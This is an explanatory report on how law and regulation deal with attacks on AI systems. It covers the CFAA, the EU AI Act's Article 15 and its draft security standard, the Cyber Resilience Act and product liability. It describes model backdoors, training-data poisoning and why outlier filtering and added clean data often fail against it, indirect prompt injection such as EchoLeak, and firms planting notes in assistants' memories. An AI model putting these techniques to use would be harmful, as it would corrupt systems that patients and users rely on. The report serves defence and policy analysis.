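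A US jury convicted a software developer, Davis Lu, of that offence in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Lu had planted code in the network of his employer, the manufacturer Eaton, that locked out thousands of users when the company disabled his account. The case did not involve AI, but like a backdoor in a model, the code stayed hidden until a particular signal arrived. It was far easier to prove than a model backdoor, since investigators could read the code, part of it had a name containing Lu's initials, and he had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly.

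In December 2024 Microsoft used the CFAA in a civil suit against a group that had used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and had sold others the means to produce images that the service's safeguards were supposed to block. The stolen keys made the access claim straightforward. A court would find it much harder to decide whether clever wording alone can "damage" a model.

Official statistics are a poor guide to how often prosecutors bring AI tampering cases. The EU directive requires member states to count recorded offences, prosecutions and convictions for each type of computer crime, but it has no category for AI. A conviction for poisoning a model would be counted together with one for wiping a payroll database.

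### Attribution and proof

The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, says the government must prove three elements beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant must have knowingly caused a transmission, and must thereby have intentionally impaired data, a program or a system without authorisation. The computer must also be of a kind that federal law protects, which in practice includes any computer connected to the internet.

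If a model was poisoned, "as a result" may be the hardest part of the offence to prove, because the model could have picked up the behaviour from other text. Retraining it without the poison to check would be very expensive, and even two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A defence lawyer could also cite the *SilentCall* experiments, in which chance sometimes determined whether the same poison worked.

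Prosecutors can avoid part of this problem by charging an attempt, because they then don't have to prove that the poison worked. The CFAA punishes attempts, and the EU directive requires member states to punish attempted data and system interference. The Budapest Convention does too, but it lets countries opt out of that requirement. Somebody still has to find the poison and connect it to a person.

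Evidence of tampering may disappear before investigators look for it. The convention requires countries to be able to order a company to preserve data for up to 90 days, renewable, but an order can't recover data that has already been deleted. A crawler may copy a poisoned comment months before a developer trains on it, and users may discover the backdoor months after that. By then the website may have deleted its record of who posted the comment. In the October attack on LiteLLM the delay was much shorter, but the attacker used several people's accounts and deleted records of the release.

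In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues called for AI systems that make investigation possible, with suitable logs, alerts during an attack and a response plan. Signed dataset logs and records of web addresses, which already help against poisoning, could also serve as evidence. The triage assistant's vendor should also keep every referral letter exactly as the model read it, because the instruction may be invisible in the version a doctor sees on screen.

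The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting notes in assistants' memories could be identified because they put their own names in the prompts. Under the EU directive, a company can be liable when one of its leaders commits an offence for its benefit, or when poor supervision lets an employee do so. Courts can fine the company, and national law may also allow them to exclude it from public benefits or close it down. It is harder to establish that these companies committed an offence, because the user clicked the button, and making an assistant favour one brand of accounting software may be too slight a harm for criminal law.

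Investigators may be unable to arrest an attacker abroad even after identifying them. EU countries must claim jurisdiction when either the offender or the targeted system is on their territory. When another member state urgently requests help, they must be able to say within eight hours whether they will answer the request. These rules do not compel countries they don't cover to hand over suspects.

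British police want ways to intervene earlier with domestic offenders. In July 2026, two heads of policing agencies used the prosecution over the Transport for London hack to argue for court orders against people who pose a risk, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). The government has since promised a Cyber Risk Order for criminals based in the UK, but has not explained what restrictions it would impose.

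### Security researchers

The same laws apply to researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed. Under the CFAA, a company can sue a researcher as well as complain to the police. To sue, it must show a violation and usually at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating what the researcher did. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that broad terms of service may lead researchers to abandon a test but don't deter criminals, who ignore them.

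*Van Buren* has reduced this risk in the US. In May 2022 the Department of Justice also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. Musser and colleagues point to a more dependable protection, a disclosure programme in which the company invites outsiders to test its system. The company's permission removes the "without right" element, but only for the systems and methods it lists.

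It is difficult to measure how much research the law prevents, because abandoned experiments leave no record. The studies of web poisoning do show that caution, whether for legal or ethical reasons, limits what researchers can learn. Graf and colleagues, for example, were right to post their comments only on private copies of WordPress, but as a result they could not measure how many of those comments real moderators would delete.

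The EU directive only encourages member states to make it legal to find and report security gaps. Portugal went further in December 2025 by exempting researchers from punishment for illegal access if they report what they find at once, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and avoid phishing, malware and any deliberate change to data. This exemption could cover someone who finds an unsecured database, but it would not protect someone who poisons a live dataset to test its filters, even if the poisoned data did no harm.

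On 9 December 2026, the UK promised a legal defence for security testing as part of its National Cyber Action Plan. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that security companies would be able to test the security of systems without fear of prosecution, but that the plan does not define who would qualify, and the defence is not yet law. A version reported in May covered only scanning internet-facing systems, required researchers to stop as soon as they found a flaw, and applied only to British nationals with a professional accreditation.

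Such a defence would do little to protect research on AI. A scan can reveal an outdated copy of LiteLLM, but a researcher can only find out whether an assistant will obey a hidden instruction by sending it one. The EchoLeak researchers got past several safeguards in turn. A rule to stop at the first flaw would have forbidden this, and Microsoft might then have repaired only the first safeguard.

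## The EU AI Act's duty to resist manipulation

Criminal law deals with attackers, if investigators can find them. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the companies that build the riskiest AI systems to make them hard to tamper with. The main duty is in Article 15. It does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in July 2026. The technical standard that should explain how to meet it is still a draft.

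Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the act lists the first group by use, and the second is AI in products that already need an outside safety check. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on loans or assists in surgery. Annex III also names emergency patient triage, so the hospital's assistant is high-risk if the emergency department uses it. It may belong to both groups, since software that helps assess patients is often also a medical device.

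### Article 15, clause by clause

Under the general rule in paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. A good test result at release is therefore not enough if a later update weakens the system.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and under paragraph 3, providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Neither paragraph mentions a benchmark for security. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but there is no agreed unit for it. An attack success rate, for example, is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

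Paragraph 4 mainly covers unintended errors and faults, and it contains the rule on feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. Suppose the triage assistant underrates chest pain in women. Busy nurses accept most of its suggestions and mark them as right, the vendor trains the next version on those marks, and the new version underrates the same patients more confidently.

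The rule fits that accident better than it fits an attack, because false marks from a stolen account are not outputs of the system, although the loop can amplify them once they have influenced one version. The vendor could also argue that the rule doesn't cover its assistant, which doesn't learn on its own between releases. That argument seems weak, because the danger is the same whether training runs every night or every three months, but the Act's wording leaves the question open.

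Paragraph 5 deals with deliberate attacks. A high-risk system must withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The provider's technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of five kinds:

- **Data poisoning**, which manipulates the training data.
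- **Model poisoning**, which manipulates pre-trained components that the provider uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion**, meaning inputs designed to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks**, which extract training data or other secrets.
- **Model flaws**, which an attacker can exploit.

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, interprets "unauthorised third parties" to include not only outsiders but also employees who go beyond their role and legitimate users who use the system for illegal purposes. On that reading, the duty covers a nurse who deliberately mislabels cases, or an intern like the one ByteDance accused. This makes practical sense because a system can't easily distinguish a dishonest employee from a thief with that employee's password.

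### Which attacks the duty covers

The general duty covers indirect prompt injection, since a hidden instruction alters what the system does. The Act does not name this attack among its five, but it arguably counts as an input designed to make the model err, which is one of the five. The bigger limit is that the duty applies only to high-risk systems.

| Attack | Does Article 15 apply? | Relevant part of paragraph 5 |
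|---|---|---|
| Relabelled triage records | Yes | Data poisoning |
| Backdoor in the assistant's base model | Yes, to the vendor that builds on the model | Model poisoning |
| Hijacked LiteLLM release inside the assistant | Yes, to the assistant's vendor but not to LiteLLM | General duty |
| EchoLeak | Normally no, because an office assistant is not a listed use | – |
| Abuse of Tay | No | – |

Article 15 would therefore not have covered most of the systems that attackers and researchers have broken into so far. The vendor of a high-risk system is responsible for weaknesses in components made by others. To help with this, Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the vendor needs to comply.

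The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into products) are not. The triage vendor can therefore demand information from the publisher of its base model, even if the model is free to download, but can't demand anything from the makers of a free gateway like LiteLLM.

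### The duty on the largest models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The postponement did not affect these duties, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

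Recital 115 of the act, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions theft, leaks, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing model weights, servers and datasets. Securing these would help against an intruder who takes over a developer's release process, as happened to LiteLLM, but would do little about a poisoned web comment, because the developer's own crawler collects it.

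The required tests might reveal some backdoors, but they are meant to find systemic risks, such as help with building weapons. A hidden phrase that makes one hospital's assistant underestimate how ill patients are would hardly count as a systemic risk. A test would also have to include that phrase to reveal the backdoor.

### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The 2026 regulation extended this concession to "small mid-caps", the next size category up.

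| Provider | Annual turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million |
| Small mid-cap, before the change | €100 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, after the change | €100 million | €3 million |
| Small company | €4 million | €120,000 |

The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. Its AI Office also supervises some AI systems directly, for instance when one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For each day that such a provider ignores an order, the office can add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For the large company in the table, that is up to about €274,000 a day.

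When deciding on a fine, national authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether the provider was negligent and what protective measures it had in place. The fine is for poor protection, so a provider with no defences could breach Article 15 even if it is never attacked. A successful attack does not necessarily mean that a provider with good defences has breached the article.

### The new timetable

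The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. The regulation's footnotes record the European Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, but some summaries give other dates. Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted the regulation.

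| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If the triage assistant belongs to both groups, the regulation clearly requires it to go through the assessment procedure for medical devices. The start date is less clear, because it depends on why a system is high-risk, and the assistant would be high-risk for two reasons. A cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

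A vendor that sells the first copy of a system before the start date can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15 until it makes a significant change to that design. This gives vendors a reason to leave known weaknesses alone, because a thorough security redesign might count as a significant change and bring in all the high-risk rules. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

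### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to specify how much resilience is appropriate, since Article 15 does not. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Without a standard, the provider must interpret Article 15 itself and defend that interpretation.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply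 even if the security standard is late again.

Besides standards, the European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late guidance and on member states that had not yet set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Her criticism has some merit on security, since the regulation left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. But the extra time is useful if the standards bodies use it to finish the standards.

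One of the standards is finished. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, which covers quality management. A company that follows it should have orderly procedures, but its models may still be vulnerable to poisoning.

### The draft security standard

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard for Article 15's security requirements. The two bodies sent it to their national members for a public enquiry in May 2026. In Germany the enquiry ran until 15 July, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, sold the draft from €149.80 a copy. No result was public by early December. The draft must pass a formal vote to become a standard, and the Official Journal must then cite it before those who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements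 it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the standard's planned publication date. Even if the Official Journal cited the standard immediately, providers would have less than 11 months before the first deadline. The draft also relies on a separate risk-management process, whose own draft standard, prEN 18228, was still in its German enquiry until 11 November, according to DIN.

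The enquiry lets outsiders comment, but much of the drafting happens in committees that few people can follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a 27 November request for more openness. The request matters for security because these committees will largely decide what counts as adequate protection.

The draft takes the five kinds of attack from Article 15 and sets out the same sequence for each:

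1. **Prevent** the attack from succeeding.
2. **Detect** attempts as well as successes.
3. **Respond** once there are signs of an attack.
4. **Resolve** the problem, for instance by removing the cause.
5. **Control** the consequences over time, so that an attack does not spread or recur.

The draft also has a part on generative models and defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning is broader than the wording of Article 15, which mentions only training data, because it includes data that a system retrieves while running. A malicious referral letter could therefore count as poisoning under the draft. A vendor that reports a "poisoning test" would need to say which kind of poisoning it tested for.

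The draft sets out when in a system's life a provider should test it, and has separate sections on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and combined attacks by a "red team" of friendly attackers. Adversarial testing involves choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating how much the imagined attacker knows. That knowledge can change the result, because someone who has a model's weights can calculate a misleading input, while someone who sees only its answers has to search by trial and error. A vendor that builds on a public model should assume the attacker has the weights.

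The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works, but its section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings. A section that short is very unlikely to set thresholds for systems as different as an exam grader and a triage assistant. Each provider will most likely have to set its own thresholds and justify them in writing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another under the draft, but must also justify that choice in writing.

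Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope. A vendor could follow it in full and still install the hijacked version of LiteLLM, because the draft leaves stolen passwords and malicious packages to other standards. (The 2026 regulation also recognises a second route, by which some systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting Article 15's security requirements.)

### What a provider would have to show about poisoning

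Suppose the triage assistant's vendor wants to show that it has dealt with data poisoning. Following the order of the draft, it would first describe the circumstances: who can change the hospital's records, who can rate the assistant's suggestions, and where the base model came from. It would then identify weaknesses, threats and risks, choose measures for each of the five steps, test them and document the results. The measures might look like this:

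| Step | Possible measure | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Cap the number of marks each nurse contributes to a training round | Access rules and a signed log of changes |
| Detect | Have a doctor check a sample of records and marks before training | The sample, the errors found and the decisions taken |
| Respond | Suspend the new version and warn the hospital | A response plan and the results of a drill |
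| Resolve | Delete the false records and retrain from a clean version | Saved versions and a list of the data behind each |
| Control | Let a nurse review every rating that would make a patient wait | Records of how often nurses overrule the assistant |

To test for poisoning, the vendor could plant false records in a copy of the training data, run the normal checks, train a model and measure the damage. A small trial can mislead, because the number of false records matters more than their share. If the vendor plants ten false records among 1,000, the attack will probably fail, and the vendor may conclude that the assistant can withstand training data that is 1% false. In the full set of 100,000 records, 90 false ones (roughly the number that worked for Souly and colleagues in fine-tuning) are only 0.09% but could be enough for a backdoor.

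The vendor then needs a pass mark. Suppose it decides that the trigger may cause the assistant to underrate at most 1% of urgent cases. If it tests 300 cases and sees no failures, the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence, by the usual rule of thumb. A single failure would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%, and the assistant would not pass. A limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without a failure. The vendor should also repeat the training several times, because the same poison can work in one run and fail in another by chance, as it did in the *SilentCall* experiments.

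Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of poison the vendor thought to plant. It would provide little evidence about the base model, whose training data the vendor has never seen. For the base model, the vendor could show what it asked the publisher, which checks it ran on the weights, and how its control measures would limit the harm from a backdoor it had missed.

AESIA lists specific techniques for providers, and the research on poisoning casts doubt on several of them:

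- **Removing outliers.** Statistical tests flag records that look unusual. They should catch gibberish, but a plausible triage record with the wrong urgency level may look entirely normal.
- **Rejecting data that harms accuracy.** The provider trains with and without a batch of data and discards the batch if the results get worse. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary results unchanged, so it would pass.
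- **Adding data.** The guide recommends enlarging datasets that are too small, including with artificial variations of existing records. More clean data barely weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data in the same format made one work.
- **Controlling access and recording changes.** This is less sophisticated and more reliable, at least against an intruder who alters the hospital's own records.

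A vendor could complete the whole list and still have a backdoor in its system. According to the guide, the list is incomplete and attacks change quickly. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a realistic poisoning test than to the number of techniques the vendor has documented.

### Is the bar impossibly high?

The University of Edinburgh's 2025 article *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that the duty sets "an impossibly high bar" if "resilient" has its usual meaning, citing many experiments and some emerging mathematical theory. A few marks on a road sign can mislead a driverless car, and coloured glasses can defeat face recognition. An attacker can also change a handful of a model's parameters with almost undetectable effects, and any product built on that model inherits them.

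The technical part of this argument is sound. At least some attacks succeeded against every leading model in the Gray Swan competition, and nobody has a general method for detecting evasive inputs. (The road sign is a poor example for the legal part, because the act leaves cars to separate safety legislation, which is to adopt similar requirements later.) If Article 15 required every attack to fail, no provider could comply.

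The opening of paragraph 5 gives the objection some support. It requires without qualification that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attacks, while paragraph 4 requires only that they be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. A lawyer reading the text strictly could argue that lawmakers left out the softer wording for attacks on purpose.

The rest of the text makes that reading hard to defend. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and the next sentence of paragraph 5 requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Under Article 8, providers must meet all these requirements in light of the state of the art. The listed measures include responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, which would be pointless if prevention were expected always to work. Although a draft standard can't decide what the act means, CEN-CENELEC's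 draft also says that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

So the duty is probably achievable, but it becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. A tool that sorts job applications needs a different level of protection from an assistant that decides how long a patient with chest pain waits. If the harm would be grave and no known defence is good enough, the appropriate measure may be a human check, a narrower use or no AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. The Edinburgh objection may therefore be right for some products.

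Regulators and courts will still have to decide how much protection is enough. A defence that was up to date at release may fail a year later. Because paragraph 1 covers a system's whole life, they will also have to decide how quickly the provider should have noticed. They may disagree about whether a poisoned web comment exploits a "vulnerability", since a model that learns from the comment is working as its developer intended. The better answer is that the vulnerability lies in collecting text without adequate checks, but someone would then have to define what checks are adequate for billions of pages.

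A court could borrow a test for Article 15 from the 2026 regulation, although lawmakers had the chance to write it into that article and did not. The regulation bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to its preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent that outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. These will influence regulators but will not bind the courts. A ruling is some way off because no provider can breach Article 15 before 2 December 2027.

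## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and product liability for insecure updates

Two other EU laws cover a much wider range of AI products than Article 15 of the AI Act. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to design secure products, repair them for years and report attacks. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and manufacturers' other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them, even if a criminal exploited the defect.

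### Installed products and hosted services

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that users will foreseeably connect to a device or network. It covers AI products on the same terms as baby monitors and word processors.

Whether the Act covers software depends mostly on where the software runs. The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, software is covered only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it and runs it on their own systems. Software that a company runs on its own computers for remote users generally falls outside the Act. But if a product needs its manufacturer's servers for one of its functions, the processing on those servers counts as part of the product.

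| AI product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking program with a model on the user's laptop | Yes | The user installs it |
| Phone app that sends questions to its maker's own servers | Yes, including the processing on the servers | The app does not work without them |
| Phone app that uses another company's hosted model | The app only | The app's maker is not responsible for designing the model |
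| Chatbot in a web browser | Usually not | The company supplies a service |
| Triage assistant that is a medical device | No | Medical devices have their own security rules |

If a company offers the same chatbot as an app and in a browser, the Act would cover the servers only in their role behind the app. An attacker who corrupts the shared model would harm both groups of users. In practice, the company can hardly secure the model for app users alone, so browser users should benefit too. Medium-sized and large cloud providers also have security duties under the NIS2 Directive.

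The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, because Copilot is built into installed programs such as Word and depends on Microsoft's servers. Article 15 of the AI Act normally does not apply to office assistants, so this coverage closes a gap.

It is less certain that the Act covers downloadable models, because the Act defines software as computer code and model weights are numbers. A model file that also contains a chat template, which is a small program, fits the definition more easily than weights alone.

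### Security before and after the sale

A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, limit its attack surface, keep out unauthorised users and protect data, commands and programs from manipulation. It must also sell the product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

This last requirement is hard to meet for an assistant that reads strangers' email, because developers know about indirect prompt injection, attackers can use it under realistic conditions, and nobody can fully prevent it. The requirement applies on the basis of the risk assessment, though a literal reading would keep such assistants off the EU market. Orrick reports that the Commission accepts that some risk always remains. If the manufacturer can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose, for example by stopping the assistant from sending anything out while it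 is reading outside mail.

Manufacturers must also take care with third-party components, including free ones. The Act's preamble suggests checking a component's update history, looking for it in databases of known flaws, or running extra security tests. Only the tests had much chance of revealing the hijacked LiteLLM release, because the project's regular updates would have passed the first check and no database could yet have listed the malware.

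Each manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the product's direct dependencies. Most of the packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted were indirect dependencies, which a minimal list could leave out. The Act's definition of a software bill of materials also refers only to software components, so the list probably does not have to include training data.

Several duties concern updates:

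- **Delivery.** The manufacturer must distribute updates securely. Where appropriate, security fixes must install automatically by default, but users can postpone them or turn this off.
- **Separation.** Where technically feasible, security fixes must come separately from new features.
- **Cost and availability.** Fixes must normally be free, and each must remain available for at least ten years.
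- **Support period.** The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

When security fixes are released separately from new features, a customer can install a fix at once and leave the features for a week. Automatic installation also spreads hijacked updates, but it is still probably the right default for people who would otherwise never update. A company with staff who examine new releases has good reason to turn it off.

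Five years of support could be expensive for an AI product, since fixing some faults in a model's weights may require retraining. A manufacturer can reduce the cost by repairing only the newest version, provided that customers can upgrade for free and without paying to change their own equipment. Customers who prefer the older model's answers may then have to go without security fixes to keep using it.

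The Commission does not count release pipelines or the servers that distribute security updates as part of the product, according to Orrick. The manufacturer must still consider production and delivery in its risk assessment. A regulator could therefore treat a badly protected release token as a fault in the manufacturer's processes.

The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €50 million. Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act does not lower this limit for small companies, but authorities must consider a company's size when they set a fine.

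### The link to the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if its design and its manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies, must also show that the product has the level of protection Article 15 requires.

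That last condition removes much of the apparent benefit. The Cyber Resilience Act's list of security requirements does not mention data poisoning or evasion attacks, so a manufacturer that meets those requirements must still show separately that it has dealt with these attacks. It must also prove accuracy and robustness under the AI Act. The main benefit is less paperwork, because one risk assessment can serve both laws.

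This route could apply to a program that employers install to sort job applications. It usually wouldn't apply to a recruitment service that runs entirely in a browser, and it wouldn't apply to a triage assistant that is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover them. The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, although some security-sensitive products need the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter one. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

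### Reporting within 24 hours

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it can compromise sensitive data or important functions, or put malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

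| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that these duties also cover products that were already on the market. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the platform sends each report to ENISA and to the manufacturer's national response team, which passes it on to teams in other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer's national team may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. The manufacturer must also warn affected users,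 but the law sets no deadline in hours.

Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting* that an incident confined to a manufacturer's internal systems, such as a break-in, must be reported under the Act only if it could compromise products in use.

A hijacked release clearly qualifies as a severe incident, but other attacks on AI are harder to classify. EchoLeak would not have triggered the reporting duty, because only researchers are known to have exploited it. If criminals did use such a flaw, the manufacturer would have to report the flaw but not each malicious email. It is unclear whether every new wording that defeats an assistant's filters is a new vulnerability or another use of an old one. If a model is poisoned, the manufacturer might not become aware of the attack for months, and the 24-hour reporting period would start only when it did.

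Most of the early evidence is about the platform's launch. Brombach reported that it was still unavailable on 3 September. Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) reports that ENISA opened it on 11 September, the day the duty began. *CRA-Meldepflicht*, a news item from the small Swiss IT company Cyberdine Systems, adds that the platform had no interface through which companies' own software could submit reports. This suggests a hurried start, which must have been inconvenient for manufacturers that wanted to practise.

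The number of reports received does not seem to be public yet, so it is too early to say whether the system helps stop attacks. ENISA must produce its first report on trends by 11 September 2028, and the Commission must assess the platform by the same date.

### Does the Act overreach?

Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who writes as a historian of cybersecurity, thinks the Act is a mistake. In CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, published in July 2026, he calls it well-intended but enormously complex, with unworkable mandates, sprawling jurisdiction and outdated assumptions. He writes that governments and companies have tried for half a century to overcome the basic limits of computer security, and that most of their initiatives failed. He wants a simpler law that relies on existing standards, practical enforcement and AI.

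The Commission proposed the Act, and its preamble gives the reasons for it. Many products have widespread vulnerabilities and receive too few security updates, and buyers lack the information to choose safer ones. An insecure product can also give attackers a way into other systems, so it can harm people other than its buyer. Because companies sell the same products across the EU, separate national rules would leave gaps and make manufacturers comply with several sets of requirements.

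Rutkowski's criticism of the law's complexity is reasonable. The Commission needed more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance to explain parts of the Act, and manufacturers of AI products still lack specific guidance on how it interacts with the AI Act. But the long-known limits of computer security are a poor argument against requiring free fixes or a secure update channel, which many companies already provide. The charge of overreach also seems weak for AI, since the Act excludes most hosted services that people use in a browser.

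### When weak security makes a product defective

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text, repeated in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, read "after 9 December". The old directive, from 1985, covers only products supplied before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December. An official correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December".

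EU countries must write the 2024 Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and normally may not give people more or less protection than it provides. If a country is late, an injured person usually can't rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to *EU*, a summary by the legal news service DataGuidance. Its definition of a product does not distinguish between installed and hosted software, so a chatbot in a browser can be a product under the directive even though the Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover it.

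A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including security requirements that affect safety, the product's ability to keep learning, and the effects of other products connected to it. The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

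Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult without help from the court. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The judge must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut any presumption of a defect.

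These rules would help a patient who was harmed because a tampered-with triage assistant delayed their treatment. The patient could ask for the model's logs and test results, which no outsider would otherwise see. They might still struggle to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software updates within their control, or from the lack of updates needed for safety. They also can't reduce their liability by showing that a third party, such as an attacker, helped cause the harm.

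A manufacturer has another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This could matter for a well-hidden backdoor in a model's weights. Countries may remove this defence, within limits, so the same backdoor could lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover a company's own losses, so a business whose passwords leak through a hijacked program would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

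### Volunteers, foundations and companies

Much of the software inside AI products comes from volunteers who publish their code for anyone to use. Both laws make the company that earns money from such software responsible for it.

| Who | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who gives a tool away | No duties | Not liable |
| Foundation that supports a free tool used in commercial products | Light duties and no fines | Not liable if it acts outside commercial activity |
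| Company that sells a tool | Full duties | Liable |
| Company that builds a free tool into its product | Full duties for its product | Liable, even if the fault was in the tool |

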